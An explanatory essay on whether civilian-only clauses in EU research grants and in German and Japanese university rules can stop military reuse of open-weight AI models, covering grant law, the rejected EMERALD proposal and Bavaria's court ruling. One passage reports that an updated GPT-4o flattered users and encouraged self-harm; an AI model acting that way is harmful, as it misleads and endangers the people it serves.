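# Can civilian-only clauses in research funding hold for general-purpose AI models?

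## What a civilian-only clause is and why general-purpose models test it

A civilian-only clause is a condition that limits research to civilian aims. Some funders write one into their grants, and some universities and laboratories adopt one for all their staff's work. The European Commission's *HE MGA* (2026), the standard grant agreement for the European Union's current research programme, Horizon Europe, requires funded activities to have "an exclusive focus on civil applications" unless a call for proposals provides otherwise. CERN, the particle physics laboratory in Geneva, has had a clause in its founding Convention since 1954. *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses at universities* (Altmann, Amaldi and colleagues, 2025) traces several more, including the civil clauses (*Zivilklauseln*) of many German universities and the Science Council of Japan's 1950 vow never to engage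 in research for war.

These clauses depend on what the research is for. The purpose of a general-purpose AI model is hard to determine because its makers train it on broad data, and it can then do many tasks they never chose. The same model can draft letters for a town hall and summarize reports for an army. If the makers publish it for download, they also no longer know who uses it.

In a hypothetical case, a consortium of universities and a software company wins a public grant with a civilian-only clause. It trains and publishes a multilingual language model so that public services such as job centres and municipal offices can answer people in their own language. A defence contractor downloads the model, trains it further on its own material, and sells an army the resulting tool for summarising intelligence reports. The consortium did not intend this use and may never learn of it.

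### From the funder to the downstream user

In Horizon Europe, the chain starts with a grant agreement between the funder, usually the Commission or one of its agencies, and a coordinator. The other members of the consortium join by signing an accession form. The coordinator and these members are the beneficiaries, and they accept all the obligations in the agreement, including the civilian-only clause. If they breach it, the funder may reduce the grant or take further measures, such as suspending payments.

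The agreement also reaches some people who don't sign it, through the beneficiaries who do. The European Commission places the clause among the ethics rules, and beneficiaries must ensure that their ethics obligations also apply to subcontractors, to partners who work on the project without grant money, and to anyone who receives a sub-grant.

The agreement defines results as "any tangible or intangible effect of the action", where "action" is the Commission's word for the project. This definition easily covers a trained model. The beneficiaries, rather than the funder, own the results. If they transfer ownership, they must pass on their obligations regarding the result to the new owner, who must do the same in any later transfer. The agreement does not require this for ordinary licences. Beneficiaries may license their results to outsiders as long as this does not affect their own compliance,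 though some calls limit licensing to foreign companies for strategic or security reasons.

That gap matters for AI because publishing a model works like granting a licence. The consortium still owns the model but lets everyone else copy it. The agreement also requires beneficiaries to disseminate their results as soon as feasible, subject to intellectual property, security rules and other legitimate interests. They must normally open their research data under the Creative Commons Attribution licence or an equivalent, which lets anyone reuse the material if they credit its authors. The agreement lists models separately from data, so the open-licence duty may not cover a trained model. The general duty to disseminate does cover it, so a consortium that releases its model is doing more or less what its funder asked.

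The grant agreement does not bind the defence contractor that downloads the model. The contractor is a downstream user, someone who uses a released result without having signed the agreement, so it has promised the funder nothing and has no grant to lose. The clause also covers only activities under the project, so on its face it does not govern what a beneficiary itself later does with the model in other work and with other funding.

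### Weights, fine-tuning and release

A language model is a very large file of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model predicts text well. Anyone who has the weights and the code that runs them can use the model. Training is expensive, but the finished file can be copied by downloading it.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, counts a model as open-weight if the public can download its parameters, even if the developer keeps the training data and code private. It calls such releases "one-directional" because a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two OpenAI models. In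 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it ran on its own servers, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It had no such option with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model downloaded over three million times a month, because it could not recall the copies.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on new data, usually far less than the original training used. It produces a derivative model, which its maker can keep private or publish. Larger models are harder to fine-tune. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight AI, describes the cost and effort of altering an open model's outputs as minimal, but Tse and colleagues point out that the largest models take substantial computing power and expertise to adapt. A defence contractor is likely to have both, or the money to hire them.

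The contractor's part in the invented case is technically ordinary. Johansson and Riihonen (2025), in *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, a paper for a NATO symposium, conclude that the ability to summarise and generate text directly supports many military applications. *O_FT@EvalLLM2025* (2025), an entry in a French research challenge, describes fine-tuning Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral, for the defence domain. The adapted versions knew more about defence, handled defence tasks better, and kept or improved their general abilities. *SALUTE* (2026), from Korea University, reports a similar outcome from a longer process. Its developers continued a model's training on open-access US military doctrine and government documents, fine-tuned it on instructions drawn from doctrine and a decade of defence news, and then trained it to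 prefer some answers over others. These research exercises show that a team can adapt a general model to defence work without rebuilding it, using largely public material, but they do not show that any army used the products.

A dataset is a file, like a model's weights, but developers mix it with other data before training, and a user of the finished model usually cannot tell that it was included. A technique can spread without a file, because once a paper explains how to train a model more cheaply, any competent reader can do the same. *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models* (Grinbaum and Adomaitis, 2023) makes this point about Stanford's Alpaca, a small language model whose makers published a recipe that others could reproduce at low cost.

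*The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024) explains why all this makes civilian work harder to separate from military work. Hickey, who works at OpenAI, uses two concepts from arms control research. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. Convertibility cost is what it takes to turn a civilian capability into a military one, in extra research, testing and integration with military hardware and existing defence systems. General-purpose models have low distinguishability and low convertibility costs. The same computing power can run a climate model or a simulation for war planning, and a language model built for customer support can be used for intelligence analysis. Hickey rates the distinguishability of training data as low and that of algorithms as very low. An examiner who looked only at the consortium's data and code would find little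 evidence of whether the intended customers were town halls or armies.

### Two meanings of "dual use"

People often call such technology "dual use", a term with two easily confused meanings, which Grinbaum and Adomaitis compare. In export-control law, a dual-use item has both civilian and military applications. In the life sciences, dual-use research of concern is research that promises a benefit but could also do serious harm if someone diverted it to threaten, for instance, public health or the environment. That usage goes back to the US National Research Council's 2004 Fink Report.

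A use can fit either meaning without fitting the other. A fraudster who writes scam letters with the consortium's model misuses it, but not for a military purpose. The defence contractor puts it to military use, which may be lawful and which many people would consider desirable.

The European Commission covers civil focus and potential misuse in separate guidance documents. Its *Potential misuse of research* (2021) gives examples that include a laboratory that reconstitutes an extinct virus and researchers who map the security weaknesses of airports. Its *How to complete your ethics self-assessment* (2021) requires applicants to all EU programmes to consider whether their results could serve purposes other than those intended and, if so, whether such use would be unethical. The consortium's model plainly could serve other purposes, but there is no agreement on whether using it for national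 defence would be unethical.

Civilian-only clauses concern dual use in the civil and military sense, which has both a legal and a looser meaning. CESAER (2026), which represents universities of science and technology, treats dual use both as a compliance category, meaning "export controlled", and as a strategic pathway by which civil research may become relevant to defence. A model can be partway along that pathway without appearing on any control list.

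### What a clause is for, and what it means for one to hold

Whether a clause works depends on its purpose, which may be to prevent military use of the results. The Joint Institute for Nuclear Research in Dubna, Russia, comes close to this when it declares, according to Altmann and colleagues, that its results "can be used only for peaceful purposes". CERN's Convention has the narrower purpose of keeping an institution, and the public money behind it, out of military work. It provides that the organisation "shall have no concern with work for military requirements". This governs what CERN does but not what others do with its findings, so CERN is not in breach if an army builds something from a CERN paper.

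A clause can also protect trust and collaboration across borders. Altmann and colleagues, who defend the clauses, argue that only purely civilian projects can guarantee results that are open to the whole world. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) makes the related argument that the line between civilian and military assets blurs as armed forces come to rely on public AI models, cloud computing and research staff. It recommends that institutions declare military funding and keep civilian and military personnel, models and infrastructure separate.

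This last purpose, international collaboration, is in tension with preventing military use. Collaboration works best when results are open, and armies can use open results without permission. A consortium that kept its model weights secret would make military use less likely, but it would also lose much of the openness that its foreign partners value.

"Hold" is also ambiguous. A clause may hold at the proposal stage, if reviewers manage to turn away military projects. The European Commission's *Research with an exclusive focus on civil applications* (2021) makes intended use the test. Applicants confirm that their research is civil, and reviewers check this during the scientific review. Work on a dual-use technology may still qualify if its intended applications are civil. A clause may also hold by binding beneficiaries while they do the work, and Commission officials can check compliance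 again when they review the project. Or a clause may hold against downstream users, so that the contractor is either forbidden to use the model or unable to. The guidance note provides for checks before and during the project, but none afterwards.

In the invented case, the consortium applied honestly, passed the review and did only civilian work. Its clause held as a screen and as a duty on the beneficiaries, but the army still got its tool. That outcome could satisfy someone who wanted public institutions to stay out of military research, but not someone who wanted the model kept from armies. Foreign partners might or might not accept it, depending on whether they judge a project by its conduct or by where its products end up.

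### The argument that the clause fails after release

Critics of civilian-only clauses can put the case against them, where AI is concerned, as a short argument:

1. The clause binds only those who signed it.
2. Release hands the model to people who did not sign.
3. No other law or licence reaches those people.
4. Nobody can detect their use of the model or prevent it by technical means.

So the clause fails once the weights are public.

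The first premise is a claim about contracts, and for university civil clauses, "signed" must include the staff of an institution that made the commitment. The second describes what an open-weight release is. Casper and colleagues add that people often modify and redistribute open models many times, in more than one country, so the eventual user may be several steps removed from anyone the funder has heard of.

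Premise 3 covers every rule outside the grant agreement. The main ones are export-control law, which generally exempts published information, and the consortium's licence for the weights, which could in principle forbid military use.

The fourth premise joins two technical claims, and both have support. On detection, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes misuse of open-weight models as impossible to monitor. Researchers have methods for working out which model descends from which, but Casper and colleagues estimate that current methods would need millions of pairwise comparisons to chart the models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. They also report that watermarks, hidden signals meant to identify a model or its output, can become undetectable after common changes such as fine-tuning. Any such test requires access to the suspect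 model or at least its outputs, which a contractor working on a closed military network would not provide.

The most promising prevention method that Casper and colleagues describe is filtering a whole field of knowledge out of the training data, which has greatly reduced some models' knowledge of biological weapons. They leave open whether this can work when the unwanted ability is closely tied to a wanted one. Summarising is such a case, because a model that can condense a benefits file for a caseworker can also condense an intelligence report.

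Premise 3 is about whether the contractor breaks any rule, and premise 4 is about whether anyone could find out or stop it. If premise 3 is true, detection would bring publicity at most. If it is false, the rule's value against a user willing to break it depends on premise 4. The conclusion concerns only downstream users, so a defender of the clause can accept all four premises and reply that the clause was never meant for those users.

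The argument is easier to make for a published technique, because a reader who builds a new model from a paper never copies the consortium's weights. There is therefore no model licence to breach and no watermark to find.

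## The EU rule of exclusive civil focus

The clause in the Horizon Europe grant agreement comes from Article 7 of *Regulation (EU) 2021/695 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), which set up the programme for 2021 to 2027. Article 7 requires research and innovation activities to have "an exclusive focus on civil applications". The rule covers the main Horizon Europe programme and the European Institute of Innovation and Technology (EIT), which together have a budget of about €86.1 billion.

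Defence has its own programme, the European Defence Fund, with a budget of about €9.5 billion. Article 5 of the same Regulation gives the Fund's activities "an exclusive focus on defence research and development". The Fund's law, *Regulation (EU) 2021/697 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), repeats the condition in its definition of a research action. It also provides for a separate ethics screening, with experts in defence ethics. Officials may not move money between the civil and defence budgets.

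The two rules make sense only if a project's purpose decides which programme it belongs under. If "exclusive" referred to what a technology can do, neither programme could fund a general-purpose language model.

The EU rules separate the budgets for civilian and defence research but don't stop knowledge from passing between them. Under the Horizon Europe Regulation, officials must avoid unnecessary duplication between the programmes, which gives the managers of defence research a reason to follow what civilian projects produce. To help future programmes avoid paying for the same work twice, Bordin, Hristova and Luque-Perez, of the Commission's Joint Research Centre, reviewed Horizon 2020 projects with results that both security and defence organisations could apply. Horizon 2020, the predecessor of Horizon Europe, was also civilian-only, but they noted that this did not stop its projects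 from producing results with possible defence applications.

### The intended-application test

The European Commission explained its test most fully for Horizon 2020, in its *Explanatory note on "exclusive focus on civil applications"*. Reviewers have to judge a project by its objectives, not by its partners or subject matter. If the applicants intend their product for non-military activities, the Commission treats the research as exclusively civil. Military bodies and arms makers may take part, and researchers may work on explosives or on chemical and nuclear threats.

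The European Commission kept this test in its 2021 guidance for Horizon Europe. Its examples of organisations in funded projects include the Italian Ministry of Defence and three state defence research bodies: Dstl in the United Kingdom, FOI in Sweden and FFI in Norway. They may join only if the research is exclusively civil. The guidance also mentions navies in projects on maritime security and surveillance, because in some countries the navy prevents crime at sea and carries out search and rescue.

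Dual-use technology can qualify on the same terms. The older note has a stricter-sounding requirement, that such research must be "fully motivated by, and limited to civil applications". This makes sense only as a limit on the research itself, meaning what the team builds, tests and demonstrates with the grant. If it also ruled out results with possible military applications, no dual-use technology could qualify, since dual-use technology has such applications by definition.

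The Commission did not regard later defence use as a failure of the rule. In the same note, it quoted its own plan to evaluate how Horizon 2020's civilian results "could benefit also defence and security industrial capabilities". It is hard to read the rule as a promise that armies will not benefit when the Commission, which applies it, was looking for ways they might.

### From the declaration to the remedies

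Applicants first sign a declaration that "the proposal has an exclusive focus on civil applications". *Is developing materials for defence purposes an eligible topic for MSCA* (2024), an advice page about the EU's researcher fellowships on the Marie Sklodowska-Curie Actions blog, quotes this wording from the standard application form. Applicants whose work involves controlled dual-use items also confirm that they will obtain any export or import licences they need.

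The review then goes through several steps, which the Regulation, the 2021 guidance and Fernandez-Ranada (2026), in *Ethics Appraisal Procedure*, a presentation for the Commission, describe between them:

1. Applicants assess their own proposal and list the foreseeable ethics issues, including any that arise from its likely impact.
2. Independent experts evaluate the proposal's scientific merit. The guidance places the check on civil focus here.
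3. Ethics experts screen the proposal. They clear it, flag issues for the applicants to deal with, or send serious and complex cases to a full assessment.
4. At least four outside experts carry out that assessment. They can clear the proposal, attach conditions or ask for more information. They can declare it ethically unacceptable only after a second assessment, which the Commission reserves for exceptional cases.
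5. During the project, officials can check compliance again, and the ethics experts can require further checks or an independent adviser.

The Horizon 2020 ethics forms prompted people to think about military use. The European Commission (2020) gave "Dual use" and "Exclusive focus on civil applications" separate chapters in its self-assessment guide. Fernandez-Ranada lists nine headings for Horizon Europe, which include neither subject. Artificial intelligence now has a heading, but the questions he gives under it concern bias and discrimination. A separate security screening partly covers possible misuse, checking for knowledge that criminals or terrorists could adapt or that could lead to weapons of mass destruction.

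A European army's lawful use of a language model fits none of these categories well. An ethics expert could raise it under "other ethics issues", but nothing on the list would prompt them to. The main safeguards are therefore the applicants' declaration and scientific reviewers who read the proposal closely.

If a beneficiary does military work in a civil project, the European Commission's model grant agreement allows termination as well as a reduced grant or suspended payments. The ethics article mentions termination only indirectly, by referring to the chapter on non-compliance, while the article on conflicts of interest names it explicitly.

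The European Union's Regulation goes further for ethics breaches in general, requiring the Commission to reject or terminate any project it has found to be ethically unacceptable. It is less clear that this duty covers military work. In Horizon 2020 the civil-focus rule was in the law's ethics article, but lawmakers moved it to the article on general principles in the Horizon Europe Regulation. However, the new ethics article requires compliance with relevant EU law, which arguably includes the civil-focus rule.

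The clause now also allows exceptions for particular calls. The version of the agreement that the EIT (2022) published had none. The Commission added the words "unless provided otherwise in the call conditions" in June 2026, after a December 2025 amendment opened one part of the programme to dual-use projects.

### What remains after the project ends

The civil focus covers only the project itself, so it does not apply to the exploitation of results. The agreement defines exploitation as the use of results in research and innovation activities "other than those covered by the action", and this includes making and selling a product.

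In the running example, even the software company in the consortium could adapt the multilingual model for an army after the project ended. But if the company had planned the military product from the start and hidden it, the declaration would have been false.

Some duties and powers do outlast the project, but few of them have anything to do with military use:

| Duty or power | When it applies | Effect on military use |
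|---|---|---|
| Exclusive civil focus | Activities under the project | Bars military work within the project |
| Duty to answer the funder's questions | During the project and afterwards | Can expose an earlier breach |
| Duty to try to exploit results | Up to four years after the end | Sets no civil limit |
| Duties on results that pass to a new owner | At every transfer of ownership | Add no civil limit of their own |
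| Funder's right to object to a transfer or exclusive licence | Only where the grant agreement provides for it | Covers only recipients outside the EU and associated countries |
| National authorities' free access to civil-security results | On request, under a bilateral agreement | Ties use to the intended purpose |

The duty to exploit results, if anything, makes defence reuse more likely. Beneficiaries must use their best efforts to exploit their results or have someone else do so. If nobody has done this within a year of the project's end, they must normally advertise the results on an online platform to find interested parties. The agreement does not exclude defence companies from the parties they may find.

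The funder's right to object would not help against an open-weight release, because a consortium that publishes its weights keeps ownership and grants no one an exclusive licence. A European defence contractor would fall outside the rule anyway.

The access rule for national authorities in the Civil Security for Society part of Horizon Europe is an exception. Member States' authorities can use results from these projects free of charge for their own policies in that area, but they must first sign an agreement meant to ensure that they use the results only for the intended purpose. EU law can therefore limit how a result is used after a project ends, even by someone who never signed the grant agreement. This works because the authorities have to ask for access, which people who download published weights don't have to do.

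The agreement has other duties that outlast the project. In a public emergency, for example, some calls can oblige beneficiaries to license their results to organisations that need them, for up to four years after the project. The Commission could write a similarly long-lasting duty about military use, at least for beneficiaries, but the standard agreement has none. The first premise of the case against civilian-only clauses is that they bind only those who signed, but this one no longer limits even the signatories after the project.

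### EMERALD, a proposal that failed

In January 2020 the European Commission wrote to the coordinator of proposal 883359 to ask how the research was exclusively civilian and why the consortium included military partners or technologies. FragDenStaat, a German freedom-of-information portal, hosts a copy of the letter with the project's name blacked out. In *EMERALD*, an investigation for the research organisation AlgorithmWatch, Chiusi (2024) identified the project from a stray mention in an official's email.

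The EMERALD consortium asked for just under €6 million for a maritime surveillance system that would combine data from patrol boats, drones, underwater vehicles, satellites and other sensors. According to the proposal's abstract, the system would let a small patrol vessel perform as well as "hugely expensive corvettes and frigates".

The European Commission's *Additional Ethics Info Report* (2019) shows that in November 2019 ethics reviewers objected that the applicants had named two military aims as major objectives: closer cooperation between civil and military forces, and a more competitive European defence industry. The proposal also described its main distribution partners as world leaders in that industry. The coordinator replied that "defence industry" had been a poor choice of words and offered to replace it with "providers of security technologies". Neither this reply nor a further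 letter in January 2020 persuaded the reviewers.

The European Commission's *Evaluation Summary Report* records that reviewers in a separate security review wanted a security advisory board and some classified documents, but did not recommend refusing funding. They were assessing whether the consortium could handle sensitive information safely, which a defence project may also do well.

The ethics panel refused clearance on 1 April 2020. The European Commission's *Ethics Summary Report* (2020) gives two main reasons. The applicants' plan for exploiting the results named the defence market as the primary target, and the panel thought the use of military bodies for civilian tasks showed "the impossibility of an exclusive focus" on civil applications.

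The exploitation plan was a sound and sufficient reason under the intended-application test. The argument about military bodies is much weaker. If reviewers applied it consistently, they would have to exclude the navies that the Commission's guidance gives as examples, and the panel itself noted the applicants' point that the rules do not automatically bar military organisations.

Later that month the Research Executive Agency's *GAP termination* (2020), a letter from the EU body that managed the call, announced that the agency intended to end grant preparation. It listed several ethics problems and called the doubt about civil focus the most important. The consortium replied in May, and the agency's *Proposal Rejection Decision* (2020) followed on 29 July, eleven months after the application deadline. Chiusi quotes the rejection letter as saying the other ethics issues "were not part of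 the grounds for rejection". The public can read only one side of the exchange because officials withheld all three of the consortium's replies, according to the list of documents that the European Commission released.

The case shows that the rule can stop a project before any money is paid. But the reviewers relied on the proposal's stated aims and business plan, and a consortium with the same technology might have given them little evidence by drafting its proposal more carefully.

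### How often the rule bites

Chiusi found no other border-security proposal that the EU had rejected on ethics grounds under Horizon 2020, and none under Horizon Europe up to the end of 2023. This count covers only one field, though one where the rule is likely to matter. The low number of rejections might mean that most applicants understand and follow the rule, or that they have learned which words to avoid.

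Comparable projects were funded. ROBORDER, another border-surveillance project, won funding although, as Chiusi reports, its documents earmarked some potential outputs for the "defence sector" and "military units". AlgorithmWatch's *MARISA* describes a maritime project that combined ship-tracking signals and satellite images with a multilingual database of world events. Neither example proves that the Commission broke the rule, because a project can have civil objectives and still expect military customers. But it is hard to see from the outside why possible military buyers were acceptable in one proposal while a primary defence market led to the rejection of another, except that EMERALD's applicants had made defence a stated aim.

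Evidence is even scarcer once a project has started. There appears to be no public case in which the Commission reduced or ended a signed Horizon grant because the work turned out to be military. Secrecy may explain part of this. AlgorithmWatch's *Border Security* reports that two years after the maritime project EFFECTOR finished, only five of its official outputs were online, none of them about ethics.

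The European Ombudsman, who handles complaints about EU bodies, proposed that the European Defence Agency release more of the ethics reports on EU-funded defence research. The agency largely agreed in its reply, *Complaint 1529/2019/MG* (2020). The dispute was about access to documents, so it did not lead to a ruling on what counts as civil.

### The dispute over Israeli firms

Israel takes part in Horizon Europe as an associated country, so its companies and universities can apply for money on much the same terms as those in the EU. In July 2025 the Commission proposed suspending Israeli firms' access to the EIC Accelerator, which gives start-ups grants and equity investment. It cited the dual-use potential of the technologies the Accelerator supports, such as drones, cybersecurity and artificial intelligence. Critics asked how this fitted with the Commission's position that all its Horizon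 funding was purely civil.

According to Middle East Eye, a group of members of the European Parliament counted 130 Horizon Europe projects with Israeli partners between October 2023 and October 2024, worth about $147 million, and asked whether the Commission had assessed the military risk. AURDIP (2025), a campaign group that opposes the funding, reports that the responsible Commissioner answered similar complaints with a letter stating that ethics screening had found no activities in the disputed projects that went "beyond the required exclusive focus on civil applications".

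The Commission's two statements are compatible, because a project can have a civil purpose even if its technology has military potential. A start-up may design a drone for inspecting power lines, for example, and an army may still want it. But the dispute shows that the intended-application test leaves out what a technology could do, which the Commission cared about when it had to decide whether to keep funding firms in a country at war. AURDIP's objections to particular partners also count for little under the test, since a partner's military ties do not decide whether a project is civil.

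The civil-focus rule is harder to apply to equity investments than to grants. A grant pays for a list of tasks, and a reviewer can check whether each one is civil, but buying shares in a company strengthens all of it, including any part that sells to an army.

### Four hard cases

Suppose a university applies for money to train a speech recogniser for hospital dictation. An army could use it to transcribe intercepted radio calls, but the intended users are doctors, so the project qualifies. Now suppose the team adds recordings with engine noise and clipped radio speech. Ambulance crews and tank crews both need a system that copes with these. Reviewers would have to judge the proposal by its named users, test sites and exploitation plan. If the plan listed makers of armoured vehicles as the main customers, the proposal would look like EMERALD.

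The same doubt applies to the labels in a dataset for drone vision. Annotators might mark people and vehicles in aerial photographs so that drones can find survivors after a flood. Specific labels can reveal a purpose, since "person on roof" suggests rescue and a list of tank types suggests military use. Plain labels such as "person" and "truck" suit both. The rule lets reviewers refuse to fund the tank labels, but it doesn't prevent a later user from adding them.

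A border-surveillance tool is a hard case because one organisation may be both the civil and the military user. A navy that joins the project and tests the tool on smugglers' boats is doing civilian work. When the project ends, the same crew on the same ship could use the tool to follow a foreign warship, without anyone needing to download or transfer anything. An outside authority that obtained the tool through the civil-security access rule could face a tighter limit than the navy that helped to build it, because the authority would have signed an agreement about the tool's purpose.

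The consortium in the running example has the easiest case for meeting the rule, since it named civilian users and planned no military sales. The defence contractor's intentions do not count against the consortium.

### When a model has no stated application

The example would be harder to judge if the consortium had proposed only to train a strong model in all the EU's official languages and leave the applications to others. The Commission's 2021 guidance excludes research "intended to be used for a military application". The proposed model passes that test, since the consortium has no military application in mind. The guidance also allows dual-use technology as long as the applicants intend it for civil applications. The model may not meet this condition, since the consortium has no particular civil application in mind either.

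The consortium could satisfy the wording at little cost by naming a pilot, such as a chatbot for job centres. But most of the money would still go into training the general model, and the pilot would reveal almost nothing about who might use that model later.

Reviewers could instead ask who is likely to use the model. The self-assessment gives them some basis for this, because applicants must already consider foreseeable ethics issues arising from a project's likely impact. But defence reuse of a capable open-weight model is nearly always foreseeable, so a rule based on foreseeability would exclude most such models. That is hard to reconcile with the fact that the Commission expressly permits dual-use technology.

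The most workable reading applies the rule to the tasks the grant pays for. A consortium could then collect multilingual text, train the model and measure how well it summarises, because these tasks serve a general civil purpose. It could not use the grant to fine-tune the model on military doctrine, test it on intelligence reports or fit it into a command system. Reviewers can apply this reading with information they already have, such as the work plan, the choice of data and the list of partners.

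They would have less information in some parts of the programme. Evaluators judge proposals to the European Research Council, which funds researchers' own ideas, on scientific excellence alone, while most other proposals also receive a score for impact. A plan like EMERALD's, which includes a defence market, would therefore not affect the score of a Council proposal, and a basic research project on language models might not have such a plan.

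Even when reviewers have all the documents, the task-based reading restricts funding only late in a model's development. The grant may pay for the costly general training but not for the much cheaper military fine-tuning, so the consortium could follow the rule and the contractor would still get most of what it needed.

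## University civil clauses in Germany and Japan

A university's civil clause covers its staff's research, whoever pays for it. Unlike the EU's exclusive civil focus, the clause doesn't lapse when a project ends, so it could stop a university in the consortium from adapting the multilingual model for an army a year after the grant ran out. Whether it would depends on the clause's wording, who applies it and, in Germany, whether a university may bind its researchers in this way.

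### The Science Council of Japan

The idea began in Japan with the Science Council of Japan, which represents the country's scientists. In 1950, a year after it was founded, the council committed itself never to engage in "scientific research for war purposes". In 1967 it extended this to research "for military purposes", which also covers what armed forces do in peacetime. Its third statement on military research, the *Statement on Research for Military Security* (2017), attributes both commitments to remorse over scientists' past cooperation with war. At the time of that statement, the council was part of the government's Cabinet Office but worked independently.

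The 1967 statement came after it emerged that the US military had helped fund a conference held by the Physical Society of Japan (The Japan Times, 2017). The objection seems to have been to the source of the money, since a physics conference is not in itself military research.

The same objection returned in 2015, when an agency of Japan's Ministry of Defense opened a research fund. The fund's budget grew from ¥300 million in its first year to ¥11 billion in fiscal 2017 (The Japan Times, 2017). Nishiyama (2021), in *Academic Research for Defense*, lists terms that should reassure academics. The agency pays for basic research on advanced civilian technology, lets researchers publish freely, and does not give them secrets or classify their results. Its programme officers do not intervene in the research.

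Despite these assurances, the Science Council objected that the agency chose projects likely to produce results "useful to the future development of defense equipment", and that agency officials, not outside experts, oversaw the work. The assurances and the objections can both be true, because a funder can leave scientists alone and let them publish everything while paying only for research the military wants.

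In 2017 the Council affirmed its two earlier statements, but it asked universities to review research proposals rather than take a vow. Each institution should set up a system to judge the objectives, methods and potential applications of proposals that might be used for military security research. The French foreign ministry's note *Grand débat autour de la recherche à des fins militaires* describes the 2017 statement as a call for caution.

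The Council concluded that institutions need to look more closely at the source of funding and other conditions before work begins, because research results "may sometimes be diverted to military applications" against the scientists' intentions. Critics of civilian-only clauses also point out that researchers lose control of published results, but they conclude that the clauses are useless.

### What the clauses test

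The University of Bremen adopted the first German civil clause in 1986. Goessner (2024), a critic of Bavaria's ban on such clauses, counts about 70 German universities and colleges that have one. Some states also wrote clauses into their university laws. *Bestehende Zivilklauseln* (2018), a list by the campaign Hochschulen für den Frieden, includes Thuringia, Hesse, Brandenburg, North Rhine-Westphalia and Bremen, as well as Lower Saxony until 2002.

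The wordings differ in what someone has to find out before deciding whether a project is allowed:

| Institution | Operative words (in English) | What matters |
|---|---|---|
| Bremen, 1986 | Members must reject projects and funding that "could serve weapon technology" | Possible use |
| Technical University of Berlin, 1991 | Applicants declare that the project "does not serve military purposes" | Purpose |
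| Tübingen, 2010 | Research "shall serve peaceful purposes" | Purpose |
| Göttingen, 2013 | Academics "strive to serve peace in the world" | Aspiration only |
| Technical University of Darmstadt | Research must "exclusively pursue peaceful goals and serve civilian purposes" | Purpose |
| Science Council of Japan, 2017 | "Prudent judgment" on funding sources, and a review of objectives and applications | Payer and purpose |

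Most of the German clauses test the purpose of research, as the EU rule does with its question about intended applications. "Peaceful" and "civilian" are different standards. Someone who believes that a strong army deters attack can call weapons research peaceful, but can hardly call it civilian. That argument might be enough at Tübingen, but it would not be at Darmstadt, where the clause uses both words.

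Bremen's 1986 wording is the strictest for a general-purpose model because it depends on how the results could be used. On a broad reading, the university would have to reject nearly all work on such models. A narrower reading, covering only projects with some specific connection to weapons, would make the clause nearly a test of the project's purpose.

None of these sentences names forbidden partners, but disputes are often about partners. In Bremen, the recurring disputes were over cooperation with the arms industry. The plaintiffs who later challenged Bavaria's ban described civil clauses as a way to exclude cooperation with military institutions. A test based on partners is easy to apply because a committee can look up what a company sells, but it is crude because it would exclude an arms maker from a project on hospital software.

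### How a university applies its clause

The Berlin clause relies on disclosure by applicants. Bremen's 1986 resolution gives the decision to the academic senate, the university's elected governing body, which must reject research with a military use or purpose. The Science Council of Japan prefers a standing review system at each institution.

In 2026, a staff initiative at the University of Kassel proposed a stronger arrangement. Zivile Universität Kassel's *Für eine starke Zivilklausel an der Uni Kassel* called for an elected ethics committee that would represent all groups at the university, work independently of the president's office and the senate, and make binding decisions. The initiative's supporters evidently thought the existing clause needed someone to enforce it.

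The operative sentences in the table set no penalty for a researcher who ignores them. A university's main practical power is over contracts, because an outside funder usually signs with the university rather than the professor. If the university refuses to sign, the project gets no money. Refusing to sign works reasonably well for controlling a new laboratory or a three-year industry grant, but less well for fine-tuning an open-weight model, which a small group may be able to do without a new contract, on computers it already has.

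Few actual decisions under these clauses are documented. People found out about the Physical Society's conference afterwards. Böhm (2026) reports in *Zeitenwende an Bremer Hochschulen* that disputes over arms-industry cooperation kept recurring under Bremen's clause until the state put it into its university law in 2015. Refusals are harder to see from outside, because a researcher who expects one may never apply. It is therefore difficult to tell whether a clause deters military projects or whether researchers never need to think about it.

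### Bavaria's ban and the argument over academic freedom

In July 2024 Bavaria passed a law to support the German armed forces, the Bundeswehr. It banned any restriction of university research to civilian uses and allowed Germany and its NATO allies to use research results for military purposes. Goessner writes that no Bavarian university had a civil clause, though the campaign's list includes one at Erlangen-Nuremberg from 2016. Either way, the ban mainly prevented future clauses.

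A trade union and many other plaintiffs challenged the law in Bavaria's constitutional court. They argued that the freedom to exclude military cooperation is an essential part of academic freedom, and that universities have a right and a responsibility to set their own ethical standards. Goessner likewise argues that Germany's constitution allows a university to restrict itself voluntarily.

The state government called its rule a "ban on a ban". It argued that the rule protected researchers who wanted to do military work and left universities free to focus mainly on non-military research.

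The court dismissed this part of the challenge as inadmissible on 3 March 2026, because the plaintiffs had not plausibly shown that the ban could breach a basic right. According to the Bayerischer Verfassungsgerichtshof's *Entscheidung des Bayerischen Verfassungsgerichtshofs vom 3. März 2026* (2026), individual researchers can invoke academic freedom against the state, but a ban on civil clauses does not force any of them to work for the military, and it removes a limit that their university might otherwise impose. Universities also hold academic freedom so that they can protect research from state control, but they cannot invoke it against their own researchers.

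The court did not decide whether the ban violates universities' right to govern themselves. The judges accepted that the ban affects a university's power to make its own statutes, but ordinary citizens could not bring that complaint, and no university or faculty was among the plaintiffs. A Bavarian university could still try to bring it.

The court struck down another part of the law, which obliged universities to work with the Bundeswehr whenever the science ministry found this necessary for national security. Only the federal parliament may legislate on defence, and the duty also infringed academic freedom. The court left in place a softer provision that universities "should" cooperate with the Bundeswehr.

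The disagreement is over what "voluntary" means, since a clause is voluntary for the university that adopts it but not for a professor who voted against it. The court's reasoning is strong against a clause that prohibits individuals from doing certain research. It is weaker against a university that only declines to lend its name and laboratories to a project, because academic freedom does not obviously entitle a professor to every contract. The ruling also rests on Bavaria's constitution, so it does not settle the question for other states, although Germany's federal constitution protects academic freedom throughout the country.

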